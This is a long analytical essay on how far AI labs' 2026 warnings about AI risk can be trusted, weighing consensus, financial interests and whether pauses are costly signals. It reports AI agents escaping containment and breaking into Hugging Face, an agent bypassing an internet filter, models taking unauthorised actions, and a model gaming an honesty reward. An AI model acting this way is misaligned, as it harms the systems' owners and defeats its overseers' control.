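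The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that if a large group agrees freely, and its members have no common interest or bias that could explain the agreement, shared knowledge probably explains it. People make the same argument about AI when they marvel that fierce rivals are issuing the same warning. Miller replies that different biases can push people towards the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess acid, not bacteria, caused stomach ulcers. An influential scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies were earning money from antacids that patients had to keep taking. These influences were largely unrelated. Barry Marshall eventually showed that the consensus was wrong by infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics.

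According to Miller's later review, his critic Jacob Stegenga thinks that diversity is useful but not essential, because experts can restrain one another's biases with rigorous methods for assessing evidence, and that too much diversity can make this harder. If Stegenga is right, a panel of similar people could reach a trustworthy conclusion as long as it considered all the available evidence by strict and varied standards. The AI warnings would still be hard to judge this way, because outsiders can't see all the evidence. When Anthropic blacks out the key figures, readers have to ask instead who the experts are and whom they work for.

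### How the warnings about AI fare

Miller's conditions apply only where there is a consensus to test, though he doesn't require everyone to agree. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but he still calls it a consensus because the rest of medicine treats the matter as settled and builds on it. Researchers who oppose a slowdown are not marginal in that way. LeCun is one of the most decorated people in the field, and in December 2024 AI Impacts found as many researchers who wanted faster progress as wanted slower. AI researchers therefore have no consensus on whether to slow down, so the question of what best explains a consensus doesn't arise.

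Some narrower claims have more independent support. Almost everyone agrees that OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July. The claim is clear, and both the agents' logs and a victim's experience support it. The people who accept it, including Amodei, LeCun, Huang and Kapoor, have very little else in common. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement is much stronger evidence than another hundred signatures from Anthropic, because they would have gladly pointed out if the story were false.

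The July letter's central claim, that AI's capabilities may run ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control them, falls somewhere in between. The signers accepted the same sentence, but it does not specify how fast is too fast or what counts as losing control. The September paper by Chan and colleagues defines its terms more exactly, but researchers still have no agreed way to measure whether an intelligence explosion has begun, as the conflicting estimates from METR and OpenAI showed.

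Several kinds of evidence support the claim. Hacking tests that outsiders can run show rapid gains, the July attack showed what a swarm of agents can do without instructions, and engineers describe handing over more and more of their work. But OpenAI's figures on its own progress and the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues are evidence against it. Anyone who cites only the findings on one side, whether supporter or sceptic, fails Miller's test of consilience.

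The people making the claim work for rival companies and for universities, and they include an economist and a philosopher. But many of them have worked together, live in the same few places, and draw on the same companies' data. The best check on whether their agreement is independent is to look for concern among people outside that circle. Most of AI Impacts' respondents were outside it, and their median estimate of 10%, however rough, suggests that people outside the frontier companies took the danger seriously long before the letter.

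None of this depends on whether somebody organised the July letter, since every joint statement needs someone to draft and circulate it. On Miller's account, a group reaches a consensus when its members agree to let a claim stand as their shared position, even if their reasons and degrees of confidence differ. Ball and Gao could both sign honestly although one was being prudent and the other feared for humanity's survival. We would have more reason to doubt the signers if the organisers had pressed people to join or hidden evidence from them. The organisers probably began with colleagues they expected to agree, as organisers of petitions usually do. That makes the list a poor guide to how many employees share the view, but it is no reason to think the signers were pretending.

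## What each group of speakers stands to gain or lose

Both signers and people who refuse to sign can be honest and still profit from their position. In September most of the questions about motive went to Anthropic and OpenAI, but chipmakers, venture investors, professors and charities have interests too. A fair test is to ask which public stance each speaker's interests would favour, and whether the speaker takes it.

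| Group | What it stands to gain or lose | Stance its interests predict | Stance observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of frontier companies | Shares, which a slowdown could shrink or a protected lead could raise; standing among colleagues; their jobs | No slowing down alone; a joint slowdown may be acceptable | Most have said nothing; 1,386 people signed a request for the means to slow down jointly |
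| Academics | Grants, access to models, computing power, consultancy, attention | Unclear | Divided |
| Safety organisations | Donations from people who fear AI; access that companies grant | Alarm, with some tact towards the companies | Alarm, with tact from some and fierce criticism from others |
| Nvidia | Chip sales | Against a slowdown | Against |
| Meta and others behind the leaders | A chance to catch up | The leaders should slow down and they should not | Zuckerberg refuses to coordinate; Musk agrees with Amodei in principle |
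| Open-weight developers and hosts | Freedom to publish models | Against controls on release | Mostly against, though Hugging Face wants to join the evaluators |
| Venture investors | Stakes in start-ups and in frontier companies | Light rules, the same everywhere | Light rules, with campaign money behind them |
| US government | Growth, a lead over China, industry donations, worried voters | Unclear | Trump rejects a slowdown but accepts voluntary promises |
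| Chinese government | Catching up; access to chips | Welcome an American slowdown; reject chip controls and limits on China | Dismissed the whole plan |

These predictions are rough. Where the table has "unclear", the speaker has interests on both sides, so those interests give no reason to dismiss what the speaker says.

### Employees and their shares

When Anthropic went public in November, its employees held shares and options worth about $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million each on average, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee more than $4 million. The filing doesn't disclose individual holdings, which vary widely. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 96% of staff hold more than $1 million and about 600 people hold more than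 $100 million. Another firm, Sacra, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees had $1 million or more in vested shares, which they already fully own.

That much money is a strong reason to oppose the company slowing down on its own. But a joint slowdown might protect its lead and raise its share price, as its critics say. An employee who cared only about her shares might therefore reject a solo slowdown but accept a joint one, which is close to what the July letter asked for. The company takes a similar position with investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads its prospectus as a commitment to let in evaluators and to do the rest only if the whole industry does.

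The warnings don't seem to have cost Anthropic's employees much so far. In April some of them could sell shares at about $26, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, and in November the public paid $83. The July letter and Amodei's first essay came out between those dates. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, so the rise doesn't show that the warnings helped, but it is hard to argue that the signers made a financial sacrifice.

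Money also matters less to people who already have a lot of it. More than 600 OpenAI employees shared $6.6 billion from a single sale in 2025, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Exame's *OpenAI já distribui média de US$ 1,5 milhão em ações* (2026). They are rich enough to say what they think, and those who believe the warnings have more to fear from a catastrophe than from a lower share price. Altman gains influence from OpenAI's success, but he has no shares in the company, so critics who say he is protecting his stake are wrong.

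Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and Anthropic will add three times as much. An early employee with $10 million in vested shares could pledge $5 million, and charities would get $20 million. If the price fell by 10% before anyone sold, she would lose $500,000 and the charities would lose $2 million. The pledge therefore reduces her personal financial interest in the share price, but gives her more reason to care about it for the charities' sake. Some of this money may go to AI safety groups that scrutinize Anthropic, and their budgets would then depend partly on its share price.

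### Colleagues and bosses

Employees also care what their colleagues think, and at OpenAI this has recently favoured caution. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that opposes strict rules on AI. They had planned to give another $25 million. Staff pressed him to stop, according to internal messages that Lovely (2026) obtained for *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. Employees warned that the donations were hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm. Brockman told staff that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and that he had no plans to give more, Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reports. An OpenAI employee who signs a mild letter about safety is therefore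 unlikely to alienate many colleagues.

Sharper criticism is riskier. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or else lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the story came out, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms.

On 1 October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all recently expressed alarm in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, recounts that Korbak had posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI does. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, including by giving some to an outside safety group. The researchers believe this was a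 pretext and that the company dismissed them for their advocacy. An OpenAI manager denied that the company fires people for raising concerns, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, OpenAI's remaining staff have a new reason to hesitate before sharing evidence outside the company.

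Companies also control what their researchers publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* cites a former OpenAI employee who said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If that is typical, the published research from these companies probably understates their researchers' worries, and there is less reason to suspect that frontier companies encourage alarm because it sells.

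### Academics

Universities can't match AI companies' pay or computing power. A doctoral student in computer science gets about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, Transformer reports, and training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Those who stay in universities may depend on a company for access, computing time or consultancy fees, any of which gives them a reason to avoid criticizing it.

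Academics would benefit in one way if frontier AI development slowed. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time it may describe a model that nobody uses any more. A slowdown would keep academic work relevant for longer and could help universities close some of their gap with the frontier. If this benefit strongly influenced academics' views, we would expect them to favour a slowdown. But AI Impacts found conference authors evenly split in December 2024, which suggests that either the benefit has little influence or something else, such as pride in rapid progress, offsets it.

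Academics also compete for attention, and safety work now attracts more of it than it used to. According to Krueger, most of his colleagues dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra of Harvard University compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A professor who warned of extinction in those years risked looking like a crank. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, which trains people for safety research, have risen about twentyfold in three years. A warning from those earlier years is therefore better evidence that the speaker believed it than the same warning made today.

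Dissenters can also gain press attention, since a journalist who has quoted a frightened scientist will usually want a calm one for balance. Yann LeCun has a more concrete interest, because investors in his start-up are betting that language models will hit a limit. But he had argued that they would for years before he had a company.

### Safety organisations

If advanced AI turned out to be fairly harmless, most safety organisations would lose their reason to exist. Many also depend on the same few donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into nonprofits, universities and individuals preparing for powerful AI, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

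Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people in AI safety form an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, safety research and prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to devote her career to the risks of AI and takes a job at a technology company, where she spends her free time reading safety papers on the community's forums. Nobody has paid her to worry about AI, but if she stopped worrying she might have to rethink her career and perhaps lose some friends.

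Researchers in a field like this can easily mistake agreement for proof. Transformer quotes a team that reviewed research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. The team compared that research with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language, when researchers who hoped for a result read too much into the evidence. Most of the papers that claimed to find scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected it.

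METR has ties to AI companies and has tried to manage them. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works there, is married to Paul Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board. METR grew out of an organisation that Christiano founded. While four METR researchers were studying Anthropic, the company offered a job to one co-author of their report, who declined it. METR disclosed the offer and now requires staff in that position to step aside. None of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time, and it takes no money from the labs. But METR needs a frontier company's permission to study it, so it still has a reason to avoid quarrels with these companies.

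The funding may be less concentrated than critics think. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post that tracks the field's money, finds that governments overtook philanthropists as funders around 2023, largely through new national institutes. It also counts about $268 million of venture investment in safety start-ups. This investment adds another source of funding but also a commercial interest, because a company that sells protection from dangerous AI benefits when its customers are afraid.

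Coefficient has also paid people to challenge its beliefs. In 2023 it ran a contest for arguments that might change its mind about AI risk and received 135 entries, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose results were fairly reassuring about extinction. The prize was small next to $205 million in grants, but a funder that wanted to hear only about danger would have had no reason to award it.

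Safety organisations raise more money when people are afraid, but so do cancer charities, and cancer is a real danger. The organisations' interests are a reason to have their research checked with particular care, preferably by people who would be glad to find a mistake.

### Chips, open models and campaign money

Nvidia has the simplest interest of any company in this debate, because more AI means more chip sales. Anthropic alone has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, according to the prospectus, as thezvi notes. Nvidia also invests in AI companies, and it recently bought Hugging Face for $13 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. The purchase gives it a stake in open models. Hugging Face has also been the victim of an AI break-in, so when Jensen Huang says existing liability law should deal with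 such break-ins, he is recommending a remedy that his own subsidiary might use.

Meta would gain if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and it did not. Zuckerberg keeps that possibility open by refusing to coordinate. In February, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Meta planned to put $65 million into two political groups working on state elections. Musk's company is also behind the leaders, yet he said publicly that Amodei was right. With such similar interests, he and Zuckerberg should have given similar answers, unless Musk expected all along that research wouldn't slow, as he said soon afterwards.

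Makers of open models have more to lose from strict rules than from slower progress at the frontier. Tom's Hardware found that Chinese open-weight models made up seven of the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. An agreement on which models Western customers may use could take away much of that business.

Venture investors have put the most money into politics. The firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders have given more than $115 million to federal political groups in this election cycle, more than George Soros or Elon Musk, according to Latin Times' *Who Is Andreessen Horowitz*. Much of that supported cryptocurrency. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) cites federal records showing that $50 million went to the super PAC Leading the Future. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain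 or delay AI development" and wants one national law instead of separate state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and Brockman, who runs OpenAI with Altman, have given $75 million to the side opposing strict rules. OpenAI's critics claim such rules would protect it from competitors. If they are right, the donations work against OpenAI's interests, which counts against the theory that it secretly wants heavy regulation. This evidence isn't decisive, because Andreessen Horowitz also owns parts of many start-ups that strict rules might hurt, and a single light national law could suit OpenAI very well.

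Anthropic has backed the other side, giving at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that would override the states. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the same network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. The two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. Anthropic and OpenAI's president have therefore funded opposite sides of the argument about what to do, although the two companies' chief executives agreed about the danger in September. OpenAI itself is not among the donors Reuters lists, and it says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity.

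### Governments

President Trump has reasons to oppose a slowdown. He wants America to stay ahead of China, and AI executives have given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects linked to him, according to a Public Citizen count reported by Common Dreams. Brockman gave $25 million of that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*. But his voters give him a reason to support one. In November exit polls, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A voluntary accord lets him show some concern without costing the donors much.

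China's reaction is harder to explain from its interests alone. A country that is behind should welcome a proposal from the leader to slow down. Chinese officials probably attacked Amodei's plan because it came with tighter controls on chips and limits that would eventually apply to them. But China's security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could threaten the country's critical infrastructure, TimesLIVE reports. A security minister also gains from a sense of threat, but his article fits poorly with his colleagues' complaint about fearmongering.

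The European Union has no company at the forefront of AI development, so it has less to lose from a slowdown. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed calls for a pause.

### What an interest proves

A speaker's interest in the outcome is a reason to give less weight to their word, but a reader can check an argument no matter who makes it. Huang profits from chip sales, but a lawyer can still look up whether existing law covers break-ins. An engineer can likewise read the logs from the attack on Hugging Face, even though Amodei profits from Anthropic.

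When people on both sides have interests, their testimony can cancel out. Suppose Amodei would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, while Huang would dismiss it 60% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it were not. Amodei's warning then raises the odds that the danger is real by a third, and Huang's dismissal lowers them by a quarter, so hearing both leaves the odds unchanged.

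Nearly all of Huang's interests weigh against a slowdown, while Amodei could gain or lose depending on what kind of slowdown he gets. Amodei has also seen models that Huang probably has not. But that knowledge only helps outsiders if he shares it, and his company blacked out the most important figures in METR's report. A reader who dismisses Amodei's warning because of his shares can't consistently rely on Huang's reassurance, since Huang owns shares too.

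### Speaking against interest

A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, but many that appear to do so don't. Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risk, for example, was more or less a legal requirement. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's risk section is still long, filling 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But thezvi thinks the filing plays the danger down, because it mentions extinction only briefly and treats misaligned models as an ordinary engineering problem.

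The OpenAI employees who objected to Brockman's donations have a better claim. Many of them hold shares, and Reuters notes that federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits by slowing the release of new models. They still pressed him to stop funding a group that fights such requirements. But their argument about losing staff to Anthropic was a business one, so some of them may have been protecting the company's value.

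Korbak, Balesni and Wang took a clearer risk, as did Kokotajlo in 2024. The three researchers criticised an employer that could dismiss them, and it did, whatever the true reason. Their statements are strong evidence that they believe AI is dangerous. Balesni's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone still needs a supporting argument, because people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

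Transformer published a long criticism of the closed world of AI safety while getting most of its money from Coefficient, that world's biggest donor. That is a statement against interest, though Coefficient's prizes for disagreement suggest that publishing it may not have been very risky.

In November, OpenAI reported that its models had only slightly increased its rate of progress. This finding weakened the company's own argument for pacing and was poor advertising for a product that is supposed to transform research, but it also gave legislators a reason to hurry less. Because OpenAI had interests on both sides and released more data than Anthropic did, the finding deserves considerable weight.

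On the sceptical side, the best example is Kapoor and Narayanan's admission that they had been too confident about companies taking basic precautions. Their reputation rests on the idea that AI is normal technology, and readers who wanted reassurance won't have welcomed the admission. The attack on Hugging Face had already made part of their mistake obvious, so some damage to their reputation was unavoidable, but they could have kept quiet about underestimating AI's progress in hacking.

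Eric Xu of Huawei suggested that American companies can see dangers Chinese developers can't. Saying so has no obvious benefit for a Chinese technology executive, but according to TimesLIVE, he went on to argue that Chinese developers should keep building more powerful models, partly because they were behind. His remark is good evidence that Huawei thinks Chinese developers are behind, but much weaker evidence about the danger.

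Huang says a lab should close if it can't contain its experiments. Nvidia would lose a customer if a lab followed that advice, but he probably doesn't expect any to, since he thinks the danger is imaginary.

### Whether the job or the belief came first

All this assumes that interests shape beliefs. But people also choose jobs because of what they already believe, so an employee can agree with her employer without her salary having influenced her.

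Some evidence favours this second explanation. OpenAI's staff warned that colleagues would leave for Anthropic because it takes safety more seriously, which makes sense only if researchers choose employers partly for that reason. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before deciding that neither was careful enough. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who worries about AI first and joins a company later, and Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers say they entered the field because of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. On the other side of the argument, LeCun started a company to pursue ideas he already believed in.

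Money attracts people too. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, and many of the newcomers must have noticed what its shares might be worth. The shares also keep people from leaving. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, said very few people had been leaving Anthropic, because they understood what they would give up, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. An employee who comes to doubt the company's plan but would lose $10 million by leaving has a strong motive to decide that the plan is sound. That usually means believing both that AI is very dangerous and that Anthropic should build it.

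If people choose employers to fit their beliefs, the charge that Anthropic's staff say what their employer pays them to say is mostly wrong. But their agreement with one another is still weak evidence, because people who already agreed chose to work there. If beliefs follow employers, each person's statements are less reliable too. The best way to test this would be to survey the same people before they join a frontier company and again a few years later, but nobody appears to have done so. The interviews by Field and colleagues compared people who already worked at labs or universities, so they can't show whether the beliefs or the jobs came first.

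## Whether companies and researchers act on what they say

When an executive calls for restraint, what his company does afterward is evidence of whether he means it. That evidence is stronger the more the company gives up, and weaker if it would have done the same for some other reason.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what economists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't check. These messages can still be informative, but less so as the two sides' interests diverge.

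In a simple version of their model, a lab knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the government knows only that every value is equally likely. The lab always wants the government to respond as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is. If the government believed exact figures, the lab would inflate them by 10, so the government learns to ignore them. The most the lab can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 30. The government then responds at the middle of the range it is told, which is 65 for "above" and 15 for "below". A lab that knows the danger is exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both. A lab that knows of more danger prefers 65 and one that knows of less prefers 15, so no lab has a reason to lie. If the lab wanted a response 25 points too strong, the government could learn nothing from what it said.

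In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how capable workers could stand out when employers can't observe ability. In his model, a degree can distinguish them even if the course teaches nothing, provided that studying is harder for less capable people. If the degree is demanding enough, only capable people find it worth the effort, so employers can safely pay graduates more.

A pause in AI training costs a sincere company as much money as a cynical one. Both get good publicity from it, but only the sincere company also values the smaller chance of disaster. A pause is therefore evidence of sincerity only if it costs more than the publicity is worth.

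A hypothetical example shows how much an action can add to a statement as evidence of sincerity. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, and that 90% of sincere speakers and 60% of strategic ones would call for a slowdown. Hearing the call raises the probability that the speaker is sincere from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that the companies of 50% of sincere speakers and 10% of strategic ones would then take some costly step. If the speaker's company takes it, that multiplies the odds of sincerity by five and raises the probability to 88%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 45%.

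This assumes that, among speakers of the same type, those who make the statement are no more likely than others to perform the act. But a strategic speaker who has called for restraint may feel obliged to act on it. If 30% of such speakers did, the act would raise the probability only to 71%. Even if the probability were 88%, the speaker could be sincere but wrong about the danger.

### Pauses and launches

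OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work in 2026, often within weeks of speeding up something else.

| 2026 | Held back | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid three days of training on one model | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | |
| July and August | OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer; Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | Anthropic finished training a new model |
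| 28 August to 3 September | OpenAI kept some small experiments on hold | OpenAI restarted the large run and launched GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 to 22 September | | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay |
| Late September and October | OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic finished training another new model |

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored these abilities in a more limited form fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when the company had put new security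 requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI said all this came at "great cost". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, less than OpenAI's president gave to a single super PAC. The delay to research may have cost far more, but outsiders can't price it.

OpenAI had another reason to slow down. On 7 August it said that Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack, might be able to hack well-protected systems without human guidance, and it delayed the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI was following its own written policy, which requires stronger safeguards for such a model, but it also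 decided when those safeguards were strong enough. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was as dangerous as it had feared, but that it could release the model safely.

The launch followed two days later. That Sunday, when Jakub Pachocki published his warning about scaling at full speed, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Axios reported that two days later the company said an even stronger, unreleased model had proved a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The August pause did not obviously hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

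The delay may have improved safety. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the attack and checked whether they targeted the surrounding security systems instead. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's figures for its own product, but a sincere company would want this kind of result from a pause.

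OpenAI's September pause went further. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on 20 September an agent in a training run had bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

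OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether it has resumed. Its November research described heavy use of AI by its staff, but that use could have involved less capable models or predated the pause. A pause that nobody outside the company can observe is closer to a statement than to an action that requires sacrifice.

The strongest evidence that OpenAI acts on what it says is its handling of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the company shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up a product while Anthropic was selling a new one. A purely commercial company might have done the same, since customers don't want a model that goes beyond the access they gave it. But a cynical company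 would have been tempted to release Astra with a warning.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed the recent departures of OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two others who had led safety or alignment work. People leave for many reasons, but a company that has promised to be more careful needs experienced staff to decide when it is safe to continue.

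### Anthropic's quieter pauses

Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and one had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic then paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. The company told Axios that the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

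Some of the events Anthropic disclosed happened months before these incidents. In February, its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding caveat after caveat to collect a reward meant for honesty. They went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environments. In April, when new environments were arriving faster than anyone could check them, Anthropic froze all changes for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

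These earlier decisions are better evidence than a pause announced to reporters, because they can't have been a response to public anger about the summer's attacks and Anthropic got little publicity for them at the time. But they also made commercial sense. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks is likely to be a worse product, and Anthropic had a valuable new model to protect from theft.

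The strongest evidence against Anthropic is that it dropped a pledge to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It removed the commitment from its policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the new version fits Amodei's later calls for a slowdown that binds everyone. But a promise to pause requires no sacrifice until it has to be kept. METR later dated the speed-up in Anthropic's progress to October 2025, so the company dropped its promise just as it was becoming harder to keep. A sincere company might have done this after concluding that pausing alone would achieve nothing, but a strategic one almost certainly would have,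 so the change should lower an observer's trust somewhat.

Critics also noticed that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. Training is better evidence of whether Anthropic acted on the essay than the launch is, because the company must have trained the model before releasing it, and Amodei's main worry was about AI building better AI inside the companies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. So Anthropic finished at least one large training run around the time its chief executive asked the industry to slow down, and possibly after.

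Anthropic anticipated this complaint in its August post by distinguishing pacing within a company, which means putting safety first when it conflicts with speed, from pacing across the field, which needs rivals and governments to agree. By that standard, Anthropic is pacing itself and waiting for agreement on pacing the field. The distinction is reasonable, but it also lets a company say it is pacing itself while its models improve faster than ever.

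### Whether they had any choice

Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had "forced" OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If he meant it literally, the pause provides almost no evidence of sincerity. A company whose agents have broken into another business faces lawsuits and angry officials, whether or not it worries about extinction. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of strategic ones would pause in that position, the pause raises the probability of sincerity in the earlier example only from 60% to 61%.

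The companies also had a technical reason to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that both traced their problems partly to their reinforcement learning environments, which can reward a model for cheating. Stopping to fix such a problem does not prove that a company wants AI development as a whole to slow.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, still saw the August pause as a good sign. She argued that pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because it has to, so a forced pause counts. Such a pause can make people safer even if it is no evidence of the company's motives.

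The decisions that went beyond the emergency are more informative. In September OpenAI stopped much more than the run that had gone wrong. In April Anthropic took engineers off new features before anyone outside the company had complained. OpenAI delayed Astra because of what the model could do, before it had harmed anybody. Each decision probably justifies a moderate increase in trust, well short of the example's fivefold increase in the odds. Neither company appears to have slowed a training run that was going well merely because progress had become too fast, which is what Amodei was asking the industry to do.

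### The prisoner's dilemma

David Sacks told the companies that if they really wanted to slow down, they could just do it. According to Huang and Isaac, Senator John Cornyn wrote on 13 September that developers were free to slow down, but that their competitors, "including our nation's adversaries", would not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise said America could not pause because the Chinese would not.

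Economists know this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented payoffs to two labs, with higher numbers better.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab slows down** | Lab 3, rival 3 | Lab 0, rival 5 |
| **The lab races** | Lab 5, rival 0 | Lab 1, rival 1 |

If the rival slows down, the lab gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for the lab in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. An executive in this position can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down first.

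But the excuse applies in fewer cases than the companies suggest. These payoffs leave out the danger of a catastrophe, which could harm the labs too. If each lab that races adds a risk that lowers both labs' payoffs by half a point, racing is still the better choice. If the risk lowers them by three points, slowing down is better whatever the rival does. A lab that slows down then gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival also slows down, and −3 instead of −5 if its rival races. A company can therefore use the prisoner's dilemma as an excuse only if it thinks its own racing adds little to the danger.

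Amodei could answer that Anthropic makes the race safer because a less careful company would otherwise take its place. That might be true, but OpenAI's founders also presented their company as the safer developer of a dangerous technology, and the two companies can't both be the more careful one.

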